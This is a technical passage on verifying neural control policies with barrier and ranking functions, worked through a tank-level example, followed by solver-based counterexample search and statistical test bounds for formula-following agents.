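A neural policy usually works with real numbers, so we cannot list all the states in a table. Instead, we can use a barrier function B of the state. B must be at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step may lead from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0. The states where B ≤ 0 then form an invariant. For liveness, a ranking function serves as the decreasing measure.

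A network with a single unit is enough to show how the check works. Let x be the level of a larger tank, and let the policy add max(0, 6 − x)/2 at each step, while users draw an amount d between 0 and 1. The level must stay between 4 and 10, so we try B(x) = |x − 7| − 3, which is at most 0 exactly on that range. The unit is either on or off, which gives two cases:

- If 4 ≤ x < 6, the next level is 3 + x/2 − d, which lies between 4 and 6.
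- If 6 ≤ x ≤ 10, the next level is x − d, which lies between 5 and 10.

In both cases B stays at or below 0, so the policy is safe from any starting level between 4 and 10.

Real numbers make liveness harder to prove. Suppose the tank starts at level 0 and we want it to reach level 4 eventually. The distance V = 4 − x at least halves at every step, but if users always draw 1, it goes 4, 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... and the level never reaches 4. A ranking function therefore has to fall by at least some fixed positive amount at every step before the goal. If the goal is level 3.5, V meets this condition because it falls by more than 0.25 at each of those steps.

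For larger systems, a program can search for B or V by training a second network on sampled states until the conditions appear to hold. A solver then looks for a state in the range where one of them fails. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and tries again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the conditions hold at every state in the range, including those never sampled in training. The search may also end without a proof, which doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, since a different B or V might have worked.

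The solver's task grows quickly with the size of the networks. One unit gave two cases, and n units can give up to 2ⁿ, although many combinations may be impossible. The second network's units add more cases. Like a shield's guarantee, the proof holds only for the environment in the model, but it leaves the policy's actions unchanged and needs no extra component at runtime.

### Agents that take formulas as instructions

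So far, each policy was for a single formula. An agent can instead take the formula as input, train on many formulas, and then follow new ones. It needs to track its progress, either with the automaton's current state or by rewriting the formula after each step to leave only what remains. For example, after a visit to a, F(a ∧ Fb) becomes Fb, "eventually visit b".

Developers can score such an agent by the share of test episodes in which it follows its instruction. But an episode is finite, so it has the same limits as a monitor. No episode can show whether the agent satisfies GFp, so developers have to score a substitute, such as the number of times p held before the episode ended.

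If an agent succeeds in all of 300 independent test episodes, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. This bound applies only to episodes of the same length, with formulas and environments drawn the same way as in the test. An agent can also have a low average failure rate over many formulas but always fail one of them. If that formula made up 0.1% of the test instructions, 300 episodes would not include it about 74% of the time.
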